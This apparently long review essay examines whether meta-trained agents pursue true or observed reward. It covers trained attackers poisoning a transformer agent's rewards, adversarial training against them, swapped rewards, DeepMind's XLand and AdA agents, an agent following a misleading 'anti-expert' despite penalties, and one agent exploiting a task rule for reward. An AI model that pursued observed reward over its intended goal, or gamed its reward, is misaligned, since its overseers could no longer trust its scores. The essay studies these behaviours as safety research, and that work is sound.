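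Subtracting 4 after a risky win gives the actor roughly the input it would get after a loss. If the alteration also applies to the five forced pulls, the actor sees five losses in a row. The probability of five losses is 0.51 if $p$ is 0.125 and 0.03 if $p$ is 0.5, so an agent that initially considered the two values equally likely should be 94% sure that $p$ is 0.125. It should choose the safe arm whether it pursues true reward, pursues observed reward or only tries to identify its task.

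Subtracting 1 after safe choices is more revealing, because one arm paid exactly 1 in every training task. Once the other arm has produced a win, an agent could in principle infer that the altered arm is the safe one and still pays 1. If $p$ is 0.125, an agent that pursued true reward and made this inference would stay with the safe arm. The shift towards the risky arm is therefore evidence against the agent pursuing true reward, but the evidence is weak, because nothing in training rewarded the actor for learning to doubt its input, and the inference is harder to make from a prediction error than from a plain reward.

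The split between actor and critic also makes the effect of the alteration unusually persistent. The critic still receives the true reward, so it continues to predict 1 for the safe arm, and the actor's reward falls short of that prediction every time it chooses that arm. If the critic had received the altered reward too, it would probably have lowered its prediction, and the shortfall would have faded.

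Wang and colleagues modelled these alterations on an experiment with rats by Stopper and colleagues (2014). The rats chose between a lever that always gave a small food reward and one that sometimes gave a large one. When the experimenters suppressed dopamine as food arrived from one lever, the rats chose that lever less often. When they triggered dopamine after a lever gave no food, the rats chose it more often. The simulated agent's preferences also shifted, even though its weights were frozen. The rats' preferences could therefore have shifted without the  dopamine changing the connections in their brains, which is the standard explanation.

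In one respect the rats provide a better test of goals than the network, because they had a second source of information about their reward. They still received the food and could presumably taste it, yet their choices changed with the dopamine. But a rat's connections aren't frozen, so the dopamine may have changed its choices by retraining it, which would be an effect of the outer loop.

### Rewards chosen to mislead

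In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) trained a second program, the attacker, to choose the false rewards. The attacker's main target was the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), the in-context agent that learns by predicting the best action.

In training, the DPT receives a record $D$ of actions and rewards from one task, together with the current state $s$. An oracle that knows the task supplies the optimal action $a^\star$, and training adjusts the weights to make that action more probable:

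$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(a^\star\mid D,s)\right]$$

The record can come from a player acting at random. At test time, the DPT has no oracle. It starts with an empty record and fills it with its own experience.

The simplest test was a bandit with five arms and lifetimes of 500 pulls. Each arm's average reward was an independent random number between 0 and 1, and individual rewards varied around it with a standard deviation of 0.3. The attacker picked a shift $\phi(a)$ for each arm, and the agent saw

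$$\tilde r_t=\begin{cases}r_t+\phi(a_t)&\text{with probability }0.4\\ r_t&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Sasnauskas and colleagues trained the attacker by reinforcement learning to reduce the agent's true reward. They penalised the attacker if the overall size of its shifts, $\sqrt{\sum_a\phi(a)^2}$, exceeded a budget of 3. They then measured the agent's regret using the true rewards.

That budget is large for this task. An attacker could use all of it to raise the worst arm by 3, which would increase that arm's average displayed reward by 1.2 and make it look like the best. An agent that always pulled the worst arm would have an average regret of 333, and one that pulled at random would have 167. The trained attackers did much less damage than that, so the figures below don't show the worst case.

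The researchers ran the same attacks against Thompson sampling. This hand-designed method keeps a probability distribution over each arm's average reward, draws one value from each distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. They also tested a version of UCB that discards each arm's highest and lowest rewards to guard against false ones.

A second set of tests used linear bandits with ten arms. Each arm $a$ has two features, $\psi_1(a)$ and $\psi_2(a)$, and an average reward of $\omega_1\psi_1(a)+\omega_2\psi_2(a)$. Only $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ change between tasks, so a reward from any arm provides information about all the others. LinUCB, the classical method for this problem, estimates the hidden $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ and gives extra weight to arms it is still uncertain about. CRLinUCB is a version designed to resist false rewards.

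| Bandit | Method | Regret, accurate rewards | Regret, random shifts | Regret, attack aimed at DPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five arms | DPT | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| Five arms | Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 97.7 |
| Five arms | UCB with trimming | 15.8 | 31.8 | 85.0 |
| Linear | DPT | 3.4 | 6.6 | 71.4 |
| Linear | LinUCB | 3.5 | 5.2 | 35.9 |
| Linear | CRLinUCB | 2.9 | 5.1 | 33.0 |

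With five arms, the attack increased the DPT's regret fivefold, but it raised Thompson sampling's regret considerably more. In the linear bandits, however, the DPT had twice the regret of LinUCB under the attack.

One possible reason is that the DPT's prior helps only when false rewards look implausible. In the five-armed bandits, every arm the DPT trained on had an average reward between 0 and 1. An arm whose displayed rewards average 1.5 fits no training task, and the DPT may give those rewards less weight than a method that just averages them. In the linear bandits, the hidden numbers come from a normal distribution, so average rewards have no limits and a shifted reward is harder to recognise as false.

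Tests with a smaller budget fit this account. With an attack budget of 1, the DPT's regret was 31.6 and Thompson sampling's was 29.9, so the DPT had no advantage against shifts that looked more ordinary. With a budget of 5, the regrets were also close, at 56.1 for the DPT and 59.5 for Thompson sampling, which the account doesn't predict. But Thompson sampling did better against a budget of 5 than against a budget of 3, which suggests that the attackers with a budget of 5 had not finished training.

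The methods also start with different information. Thompson sampling treats the five arms as unrelated and isn't given the range of their averages, so the DPT has an advantage from its training. LinUCB is given the way the ten arms are linked, which is the most useful thing the DPT could have learned. The link also makes false rewards more harmful, because a false reward from one arm distorts an agent's estimate of every arm. LinUCB keeps testing arms with uncertain estimates, while the DPT may have learned from accurate records that a few rewards are enough to choose an arm.

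Transformers that received rewards as input also learned to use them differently depending on what they were trained to imitate. Sasnauskas and colleagues used Algorithm Distillation to train another transformer to reproduce the learning histories of Thompson sampling. Under the attack aimed at the DPT, this transformer's regret in the five-armed bandits was 84.5, closer to Thompson sampling's than to the DPT's.

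### Training on false rewards

Sasnauskas and colleagues then trained the DPT to resist attacks. They ran it in 200 tasks at once, each with its own attacker. After each round, the attackers adjusted their shifts to do more damage, and the DPT was trained to predict the oracle's action from the falsified record. Regret rose sharply in the first few rounds and then fell. The table compares the original DPT with the adversarially trained version after 20 rounds of training in the bandits and several hundred in Darkroom2. "Attacked" means under an attack aimed at the original DPT.

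| Environment | Measure | DPT, accurate rewards | Adversarially trained, accurate rewards | DPT, attacked | Adversarially trained, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five arms | Regret | 11.5 | 13.0 | 59.4 | 24.8 |
| Linear bandit | Regret | 3.4 | 3.9 | 71.4 | 2.5 |
| Darkroom2 | Reward | 306.8 | 267.4 | 143.5 | 267.5 |
| Miniworld | Reward | 110.0 | 112.7 | 70.2 | 116.8 |

Darkroom2 is a 5-by-5 grid with two invisible goals that give rewards of 1 and 2 per step. In Miniworld, the agent moves through a 3D scene and has to find out which of four coloured boxes is rewarded. The extra training greatly reduced the harm from attacks in all four environments. When rewards were accurate, it lowered the agent's reward only slightly in the bandits, where the margins of error nearly meet or overlap, but by about 13% in Darkroom2.

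The adversarially trained agent seems to have learned to interpret its rewards differently. It hadn't simply learned to ignore them, since an agent that did so in the five-armed bandit could only guess, and would have a regret of about 167. The belief formula helps to explain how the agent's interpretation changed.

Suppose an arm's average reward is either 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent sees a reward of −1 from it. If all rewards are accurate, the arm is very unlikely to produce −1 in either case, but it is about 600,000 times more likely to do so if its average is 0.1. The agent would need about four rewards of 0.9 to undo the effect on its belief. If 40% of rewards may be false, the correct probability for a displayed reward is a mixture:

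$$P(\tilde r\mid a,M)=0.6\,P_{\text{true}}(\tilde r\mid a,M)+0.4\,P_{\text{false}}(\tilde r\mid a,M)$$

Suppose that false rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between −3 and 4. The −1 is then almost certainly false, and it favours the lower average by only 1.02 to 1. An agent trained on accurate rewards should treat the −1 as overwhelming evidence for the lower average, while an agent trained on partly false ones should give it almost no weight. Sasnauskas and colleagues similarly describe their agent as working from a "corrected" posterior that allows for the corruption.

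In the real attack, each arm's shift stays the same throughout the lifetime, so it is easier to correct. The displayed rewards from a heavily shifted arm fall into two clusters, and the larger one is accurate. A network that learned to rely on the larger cluster could recover the arm's true average.

The agent may even have learned to use the attacks to identify the best arm. An attacker that always lowers the best arm's reward reveals which arm that is, much as the eleventh arm's small payout identified the target in the 2016 bandit. With five arms, the agent's regret was 24.2 against attackers trained to harm it and 38.7 against random shifts in reward. The original DPT did much worse under trained attacks than under random ones. In the linear bandit, the agent's regret was lower under trained attacks than with accurate rewards, though the margins of error overlap.

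The correction depends on the kind of attack the agent trained on. It carried over to larger shifts of the same type, since an agent trained against a budget of 1 had a regret of only 35 against attackers with a budget of 5. But it largely failed against adaptive attackers, which can change their shifts in response to the agent's choices. Regret rose from 22.8 against fixed attackers to 88.1 against adaptive ones, not much below the original DPT's 97.9. Training against adaptive attackers reduced regret against them to 37.1, but the resulting agent had a regret of 21.3 when rewards were accurate.

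These experiments provide good evidence that training can change how an agent interprets its reward input. They provide less evidence about goals, because the DPT's outer loop in effect trains the network to agree with the oracle, not to maximise reward. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced 30% of the oracle's answers with the second-best arm, the adversarially trained agent's regret doubled to 25.9 even with accurate rewards. Those rewards showed which arm was best, so an agent trying to maximise reward would have had no reason to copy the oracle's mistakes.

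An RL² agent might learn the same correction, as the Bayesian theory predicts, if its outer loop used the true reward while the reward in its input was sometimes false. But if the outer loop also used the false rewards, training would favour an agent that pursued them. To teach the correction, the designers would therefore need a reliable record of true reward during training, which the oracle supplied here.

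### A reward larger than any seen before

In one incident in Darkroom2, partway through adversarial training, an attacker added 1 to the better goal's reward, so that 2 appeared as 3. The DPT's original training had included no rewards of 3. This resembles the earlier thought experiment in which arm 11 always appears to give a reward of 5.

An agent pursuing the observed reward should have stayed at that goal, because no other square could show more than 2. The DPT instead settled at a square with a low reward, so it had evidently not learned a general rule that larger numbers are better. By the next round of training, it had learned to disregard the false 3 and go to the goal anyway.

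This is one illustrated run with an agent trained to imitate, so it is weak evidence about meta-trained agents in general. The DPT's failure also didn't serve any obvious goal, since both its true and its observed reward were low. An unfamiliar number seems to have disrupted its behavior, and that is the result that would be hardest to interpret in Hubinger's test.

### Swapping good and bad

In *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Kirsch and colleagues trained an RL²-type agent on a grid where it could see a heart and a trap. During training, the heart always gave a reward of 1 and the trap −1. At test they swapped the two values, and the agent kept collecting hearts, losing reward each time.

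The true reward changed along with the observed one, so the two stayed equal. An agent that pursued either reward and could learn from its losses would have switched to traps. By Hubinger's criteria, this agent seems to have internalised the goal of collecting hearts.

The task prior explains the result equally well. Hearts were good in every training task, so the agent never needed information from the reward input, and outer-loop training did not favor responding to it. Kirsch and colleagues give a similar example with bandits, in which a network trained only on tasks where the first arm is much better than the second will learn to pull the first arm whatever rewards it receives.

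They compared this agent with their own design, which treats all inputs alike. It has no built-in way to favor the heart's input channel over the trap's, so it has to learn which object is good during each lifetime. Its reward started near zero and improved, both before and after the swap. It can adapt to the swap because its architecture makes swapping the two rewards equivalent to swapping the two input channels. The drawback is that it starts every lifetime with no preference for hearts, even when hearts are good.

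Wang and colleagues' actor and the heart-collecting agent both received reward information and had frozen weights, but only the actor changed its choices. This is most likely because the better arm varied between the actor's training tasks, so it had to use the reward information to choose well. A test of whether an agent follows an altered reward therefore partly measures how useful reward information was in training.

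A language model can also fail to follow reversed rewards. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) describes language models that attempt a task repeatedly, with their earlier attempts and true, flipped or random rewards in the context. Much of the models' improvement did not depend on the rewards. Rewards mattered most on MBPP+, a set of programming problems, where they accounted for only half of the improvement.

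On ScienceWorld, a text-based world of science tasks, models performed about as well with flipped numerical rewards as with true ones. When the experimenters replaced the numbers with four labels, from "failure" to "success", flipping the labels did reduce performance, so the models probably interpreted words more easily than numbers. A model may simply imitate the attempts in its context, whatever rewards accompany them. These models also learned mainly from text rather than from a series of reward-based tasks, so the result with flipped numbers is poor evidence about RL² agents.

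### Removing the reward

Researchers have removed the reward input more often than they have falsified it. In the 2016 bandit experiments, removing it reduced performance to chance. *MAMBA* (2024) reports a similar result for a meta-reinforcement learning agent that learns a model of its world. On the Rooms-3 task, the agent's return fell from 156.2 to 11.5 without the reward input. The paper attributes this to the agent no longer being able to tell which task it was in.

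*Vintix* (2025) describes a large transformer that learns by imitating the histories of improving agents. A version trained without rewards performed worse, and it improved more slowly on the Meta-World robot-arm tasks. *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives* (2019) describes a system that learns its own training rule. Its developers didn't try removing the reward because they expected the effect on generalisation to be "disastrous".

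All these results confirm that reward is useful, but they can't show what the agent uses it for. All three explanations predict that removing the reward input will lower the agent's score, since an agent needs reward to estimate true reward, to find high observed reward and to identify its task. How to interpret the score also depends on when the input is removed. An agent trained without it can learn to make the best of its other inputs, so its score shows how much information they contain. If the input is removed only at test, the agent may do badly just because it has never had to act without it.

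Giving the agent a constant reward of 0 differs from the other changes because 0 is an ordinary reward in many tasks. To an agent looking for a goal, it means that the goal is somewhere else. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) describes this test on an in-context transformer that builds an internal map of mazes and grids. On that map, the rewarded place was sometimes further from the other places with the true rewards than with every reward set to 0. The test compared only the maps, so it doesn't show how the change would affect the agent's route.

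### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have run Hubinger's reward side-channel test in full. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, lists it among proposed experiments. The closest studies each lack something the test needs.

| Experiment | Outer loop maximises reward | Observed and true reward differ at test | Agent has other evidence of true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
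| Altered prediction errors | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Attacks on DPT | No | Yes | Only what its prior provides |
| Swapped heart and trap | Yes | No | Not after the swap |

An experimenter could adapt the heart-and-trap world by letting the values of the two objects vary between training tasks, so that the agent has to learn them, and by adding an accurate lamp like the one in the earlier two-armed bandit. At test, reversing only the reward input would make the agent choose between following the lamp and following that input. Hubinger's comparison group without the reward input would show how well the lamp works alone, and his group that sees rewards in advance would show how an agent behaves when it simply follows the reward input.

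Reversing the reward also makes it unfamiliar, at least in combination with the lamp, so the experiment would need a control. Doubling every reward would be a good one because it leaves the best action unchanged. An agent pursuing either reward should behave as before, and any drop in performance would have to come from the unfamiliar numbers. No published test seems to rescale or delay the reward input of a trained RL² agent. In the nearest recent work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changes what language models believe about their graders instead of the reward they see.

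## Large agents trained in generated 3D worlds

Most of the agents described so far were small and had trained on narrow families of tasks, so their failures might not occur in larger agents with broader training. Between 2021 and 2023, DeepMind trained three agents in procedurally generated 3D worlds, which offer far more variety than a simulated ant or a five-armed bandit. Only two of the three receive their reward as an input.

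### Worlds and goals made by a program

The first agent learned in XLand, an environment that Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues built and described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). Each XLand task combines a world, a goal for each player and the behaviour of any other players. A program generates each world by laying out floor tiles on several levels, connected by ramps, and then adding cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. A nine-by-nine floor alone allows more than 10¹⁶ layouts. Each player carries a gadget, which can either freeze an object for five seconds or remove an object or player for three.

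The program builds goals from simple statements, such as "I am holding a purple sphere" or "the black cube is near the yellow pyramid". A goal can have several options, each requiring one or more statements to be true at once. The reward in state $s$ is

$$r_g(s)=\max_i\,\min_j\,\phi_{ij}(s)$$

where $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 if the $j$th statement of option $i$ is true and 0 if it is false. The player therefore earns 1 at every step on which at least one option is fully satisfied, and 0 otherwise. An attempt lasts 900 steps, or two minutes.

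The agent receives a first-person image, the forces on any object it is holding and an encoding of its goal. The goal defines the reward, but the agent doesn't receive the reward itself, so it has to judge from the image whether it has succeeded. Stooke and colleagues trained part of the network to predict which of the goal's statements were true. They also used the previous reward as an input to a second set of value estimates, but only to speed up training, and the policy never had access to it.

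Like the mouse looking for cheese, this agent therefore can't pursue observed reward. Its behavior can still show what a broadly trained agent does in a situation its training excluded.

### Trial and error without reward

Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents, with each new generation starting by imitating the best agent of the previous one. They continually adjusted the training tasks to keep them neither too easy nor too hard. The final agent earned some reward on 95% of the generated test tasks, though this is a lenient measure, since one rewarded step out of 900 counts as success. The researchers concluded that a person could not have earned any reward on the remaining tasks, most of which required making an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor.

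The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, many of which the generator could produce very rarely or never. The final agent's average reward on these was 585 out of 900. In capture the flag, which it had never seen in training, it took the cube from its opponent's base and usually found its way back to its own base. In "Stop Rolling", an agent earned reward while it was not holding a sphere and the sphere was not touching the floor at the bottom of a slope. An agent from the fourth generation kept picking up the sphere and dropping it, earning reward during each fall. The final agent threw the sphere up the slope and often managed to trap it against a wall with its body.

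The agent did less well in a version of rock, paper, scissors in which players hold coloured spheres. The opponent always went for the yellow sphere, which a purple one beats. The agent learned to steal the yellow sphere but never deliberately went for the purple one.

The agent's behaviour was most interesting when it had no ready solution. In one task, it had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp, a situation that the world generator never produces. It walked around as if looking for a ramp, then began throwing objects about. After about five seconds, a slab landed against the upper floor, and the agent froze it in place and walked up. In another task, a purple cube had to be near both a black cube and a yellow cube, but the black and yellow cubes could not be near each other. The agent rearranged the cubes for about 50 seconds, stopping to look at them, until it found a correct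 arrangement and left them alone.

Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may fall back on experimenting when it doesn't know what to do. An earlier stage of training may have encouraged this. The first two generations of agents earned reward for satisfying a goal, then for undoing it, then for satisfying it again, which taught them to keep changing things. Throwing objects around is a good strategy in XLand, where solving most problems means putting objects in the right places. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the strategy works.

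In both examples, the agent kept trying until the goal's conditions were met and then stopped, without any reward to indicate success. This is good evidence that an agent can pursue a stated goal in circumstances it never trained in. It doesn't show that the agent could learn an unknown goal from reward, because the agent was given the goal in every task.

### AdA and learning over several attempts

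DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA, comes closer to RL². Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, gave it one to six attempts at each training task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and kept its memory between attempts. They also added rules to XLand that transform objects. For example, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube appear. The agent may see all of a rule, part of it or none. It always sees its goal but often has to discover how to achieve it.

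AdA receives a first-person image, its goal, the visible rules, its last action, its last reward, and the time and attempts remaining. The input includes the reward three times because AdA inherited some of its input format from the 2021 agent. A transformer processes these inputs, and its weights stay fixed at test time, as in RL².

In one test task, "Wrong Pair Disappears", AdA has to hold a black cube, but there isn't one at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube from the right pair of objects, and another destroys objects that the agent needs. With only one or two attempts, AdA tries different combinations and sometimes reaches a dead end. With more attempts, it goes to the right objects and combines them more efficiently. After eight attempts, it scores close to a version whose weights the researchers had trained further on the test tasks.

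Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks whose games were not in the training set. Having more attempts improved its final attempt on over 80% of the tasks, with the largest gain between one attempt and two. It continued to improve with as many as 13 attempts, although it never had more than six in training. One of AdA's inputs is the time left until its last attempt. In the longest of these tests, this input started at 480 seconds, compared with at most 200 in training. By contrast, Duan and colleagues' maze agent took longer routes when it had more attempts than in training.

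AdA stopped improving after 13 attempts. Training it with up to 24 attempts greatly extended this limit, especially when the researchers also lengthened its memory. AdA's inner loop could therefore keep learning somewhat past the number of attempts used in training, but that number still affected how long it kept learning.

These results show that AdA can learn new tasks from the generator that produced its training tasks, but not that it can learn unfamiliar kinds of tasks. Duan and colleagues' 1,000 test mazes were new in the same sense.

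Bauer and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks (50,000 worlds and 500,000 games) scored higher than those trained on 200 million (4,000 worlds and 50,000 games), particularly on the tasks they found hardest, and the larger of two networks benefited more. The researchers think large networks are especially prone to overfitting a small pool. If so, some of the memorising that Kirsch and colleagues saw in their classifiers may occur even with 50,000 games, though here it reduced performance without preventing adaptation.

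The type of memory mattered, as it did for those classifiers. An ordinary recurrent network of the same total size did not adapt in XLand, but adding an attention mechanism, which looks up stored memories, recovered most of the transformer's performance. This is further evidence that memory may have limited the early RL² agents.

### A task that people could solve

For a harder test, Bauer and colleagues wrote 30 single-player tasks by hand and compared AdA with 100 people. Each person first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and rules. Both AdA and the human players improved with more attempts, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply. The absolute scores are harder to compare because the human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores.

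In the comparison, people could also solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't. One was "Spacer Tool", where the player has to use one object as a tool to move another, which Bauer and colleagues call "extremely rare in XLand". AdA could solve some tasks that people couldn't, such as "Small Workstation", probably because such tasks need very precise control.

The obvious explanation for AdA's failure on Spacer Tool is its task prior. If pushing one object with another almost never helped in training, AdA has little reason to try it, and without trying it, AdA can't learn from the reward that it works. The human players had the same amount of practice in XLand for every task, but they also had years of experience with sticks, spoons and brooms. Their success on this task is therefore stronger evidence of a better prior than of faster learning.

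AdA might also fail Spacer Tool because it can't carry out the movement. Another of Bauer and colleagues' experiments could be adapted to test this. They let a better-trained agent control AdA's body during the first attempt, while AdA received the usual images and rewards. Although AdA had never trained this way, it then did better on its own attempts than it did without the demonstration, but not as well as the demonstrator. If a demonstration enabled AdA to solve Spacer Tool, that would suggest it had lacked the idea of using a tool. If AdA still failed after seeing the solution earn reward, it would lack either the skill or the ability to learn from what it had seen.

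In early tests, human demonstrations worked remarkably well on some tasks, but Bauer and colleagues also found that the demonstrations could not overcome the limits of AdA's training distribution. On at least some tasks, then, being shown what to do does not seem to be enough for AdA to succeed.

Spacer Tool doesn't show which reward AdA pursues, because an agent pursuing true reward and one pursuing observed reward would both fail if they never found any reward. The 2021 agent had better luck in the task with the missing ramp, where it happened to throw a slab into a useful position.

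### Setting the goal against the reward

AdA's successes don't show what it pursues either. In training, the reward input was 1 exactly when the stated goal was satisfied. An agent could try to satisfy the goal and use the reward only to confirm that it had. Another could try to make the reward input 1 and use the goal as a hint about how. Both agents would earn the same reward on all of Bauer and colleagues' tasks.

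An experimenter could separate them by making the two inputs disagree. Suppose AdA is in a room with a black cube and a yellow sphere, and its goal is to hold the cube. The reward input is 1 only while AdA holds the sphere, but the experimenter scores AdA on holding the cube. A demonstrator could use the first attempt to pick up each object in turn, so that AdA knows about both. AdA would then have several attempts of its own.

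If AdA kept choosing the cube, it would not be pursuing observed reward, since it had seen that the sphere produced more. If it switched to the sphere, it might be pursuing observed reward, or it might be pursuing true reward and have concluded that the stated goal was wrong. The stated goal and observed reward always agreed in training, as the lamp and the reward input did in the earlier bandit, so AdA has no good reason to trust one over the other and the task prior gives no definite prediction.

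XLand has one advantage over a bandit for this purpose, which is that its reward input is always 0 or 1. Both values would be familiar to the agent, and only their combination with the goal would be new. The experimenter would have to change all three copies of the reward, because otherwise AdA might rely on one that was still accurate.

It would also help to check first whether AdA uses its reward input at all. The heart-collecting agent ignored its reward because hearts had always been good, and AdA likewise never needs reward to identify its goal. It might still need reward to tell when it has succeeded. For example, two objects count as "near" when they are up to one metre apart, which may be hard to judge in an image 96 pixels wide. Removing the reward input at test time would give some idea of how much AdA relies on it. Bauer and colleagues' main experiments vary the network, its memory,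 the choice of training tasks and the use of demonstrations, but none gives AdA a reward that conflicts with its goal.

### The anti-expert

An agent that DeepMind trained in 2022 did face a conflict between its reward input and another source of information. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested it in a 3D world where it had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. The order changed from one lifetime to the next, so the agent had to work it out each time. During training, it often had a partner, an "expert" bot that visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow this bot.

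At test, Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent kept following the anti-expert even though it received −1 for each wrong sphere. Over 100 runs with five spheres, it scored far worse than a random policy. Acting randomly or doing nothing usually gives a total of 0 or 1.

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, who built the agent, report in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) that they fed the previous step's reward into its network, so the agent received these penalties as an input. Nobody falsified that reward, so the observed and true rewards were equal throughout. An agent competently pursuing either reward should have stopped following the anti-expert.

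The agent could have found a better route without losing much reward. The first sphere always gives 1, and the agent can complete the cycle in either direction. With five spheres, two of the remaining four are correct as the second stop, so a random choice would be right half the time. Standing still would also have ended the penalties, as it would have for the ant that walked the wrong way.

Shah and colleagues present this as an example of goal misgeneralization. Their definition requires the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that it could learn to do the task well with a little more training. The agent doesn't have to represent a goal internally. For contrast, they turned the agent's observations upside down, and it got stuck near the edge of the map. That failure doesn't qualify as goal misgeneralization because the agent no longer did anything competently.

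It is less clear whether the anti-expert case fully meets the capability condition. The agent could get around obstacles and follow a partner, but Bhoopchand and colleagues found that it could not solve the task when the bot was absent throughout. It may have noticed the penalties but not known how to search for the right order.

Some of their other tests make that explanation less likely. In these, they plotted the agent's path over single lifetimes in which the bot changed its behaviour or left halfway through.

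| First half | Second half | What the agent did in the second half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bot shows a correct route | Bot leaves | Continued on the correct route |
| Bot shows a correct route | Bot shows an incorrect route | Followed the incorrect route |
| Bot shows an incorrect route | Bot leaves | Repeated the incorrect route |

In the second row, the agent had already followed a correct route and earned reward for it. The first row shows that it could remember such a route and repeat it alone. It therefore had the information and skill to keep earning reward, but it followed the bot into a series of penalties. This is better evidence of goal misgeneralization than the anti-expert result alone, although each row describes only one plotted lifetime.

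The last row shows that the agent repeated the wrong route after the bot had gone. This fits a goal of reproducing whatever route it has been shown. A goal of only staying close to the bot would not explain it.

### Why the penalties had so little effect

The task prior may explain this. Every partner in training was a near-perfect expert, so the agent never trained with a partner that led it to the wrong spheres. When the agent touched a wrong sphere by accident, as it must sometimes have done, the best response was to return to the expert's route. An agent with this prior would interpret a penalty as its own mistake and might follow the anti-expert even more closely.

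Such an agent could still be pursuing reward with a mistaken belief about how to get it, so the anti-expert test doesn't entirely rule out the other two explanations. It does rule out an agent that can use repeated penalties to revise its belief about the partner, an ability that pursuing reward in an unfamiliar situation requires.

The network may also have learned to give its reward input little weight. While the agent followed an expert, the reward added almost no information beyond what the expert's route provided. Bhoopchand and colleagues found a unit in the network's memory whose activity rose whenever the agent entered a sphere, whatever reward it received. This shows that the network tracked visits separately from their rewards, but one such unit isn't evidence that the whole network ignored reward.

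The training method probably made the agent more dependent on its partner. To measure this dependence, Bhoopchand and colleagues used the score

$$CT=\frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}+\frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{half}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}$$

$E$ is the expert's own reward. $A_{\text{full}}$ is the agent's reward when the expert is present throughout, $A_{\text{half}}$ is its reward when the expert leaves halfway, and $A_{\text{solo}}$ is its reward alone. An agent that can only follow the expert scores about 0.75, because it earns roughly $E$, half of $E$ and nothing in those three conditions. An agent that also remembers the route scores about 1. An agent that does equally well without the expert scores about 0.

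In a small, flat world with four spheres, agents went through all of these stages, learning first to follow, then to remember, and finally to work out the order themselves by trying different spheres. Their $CT$ score rose towards 1 and then fell back towards 0, while their reward kept rising. Pairing an agent from the last stage with an anti-expert would show whether knowing how to experiment is enough to make it abandon a bad guide.

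The agent that Shah and colleagues tested never became independent of the expert. Bhoopchand and colleagues wanted an agent that learns from others, so they made its training worlds harder whenever its $CT$ score was high enough, which kept the expert useful. The same outer objective and reward input could therefore produce an agent that experiments or one that copies, depending on how the training tasks changed.

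### Training with less reliable partners

Both groups suggest training the agent with a wider range of partners, so that it learns when to follow. The belief formula shows how few bad partners a perfect learner would need. Suppose one training partner in 1,000 is an anti-expert, and an agent following a good partner touches a wrong sphere by accident 5% of the time. An anti-expert leads to a penalty at every sphere after the first, so each penalty multiplies the odds that the partner is bad by 20. After three penalties, the odds are

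$$\frac{1}{999}\times 20^3\approx 8$$

or about 8 to 1 that the partner is an anti-expert. If bad partners never occur in training, the odds stay at zero.

Real training would probably need more than one bad partner in 1,000, because at that rate an agent that always followed its partner would lose very little reward on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mouse needed more than a few unusual mazes for the same reason.

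Shah and colleagues tested the general remedy on simpler agents. In one grid world, an agent collects apples for reward and can pick up shields that protect it from monsters. Monsters are nearly always present during the first 25 steps, so shields are useful, but later the agent has often destroyed all the monsters. Agents trained on 25-step attempts kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so gathered fewer apples, even though shields had never directly earned them reward. Agents trained on 100-step attempts behaved almost exactly like those trained on the full 200 steps.

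In the platform game CoinRun, an agent trained with the coin always at the far right of the level ran there even when the coin was elsewhere. Placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in test levels.

These remedies depend on the designers knowing what to vary. Bhoopchand and colleagues varied the size of the world, its bumps and obstacles, the expert's speed and how often the expert disappeared, but not whether the expert took the right route.

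## Language models given different beliefs about what is rewarded

A language model may have read about how AI companies reward their models during training, and it can act on that knowledge even in a task where it is shown no reward. Researchers can therefore change what the model believes about reward instead of changing a reward value in its input.

### How far language models resemble meta-trained agents

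AI companies train language models by reinforcement learning on large collections of coding, mathematics and other tasks. The model writes an answer, a program called a grader scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is an outer loop over many tasks. The model's context serves as its memory of what it has written so far, so within one answer it can try an approach, see that it fails and try another. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats such training as a meta-reinforcement-learning problem in which the model should minimise its total regret over the text it is allowed to write.

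Ordinary training of this kind lacks one feature of RL². The model makes several attempts at each task, but each starts afresh, so it gains nothing by using one attempt to gather information for the next. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, linked up to three attempts into one lifetime. Their model reads its earlier attempts and its own written reflections on them, and the training algorithm credits an action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ with

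$$G_t^{(n)}=g_t^{(n)}+\sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1}\gamma^{\,m-n}\,g_0^{(m)}$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward from that step to the end of the attempt, and the sum adds the reward from later attempts, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ of 0.6 for each attempt in between. An action that fails but reveals something useful can therefore still earn credit. Compared with an agent trained in the ordinary way, the resulting agent's success rate was 11 percentage points higher on Sokoban puzzles, 14 points higher on Minesweeper and 19 points higher on tasks in a simulated web shop.

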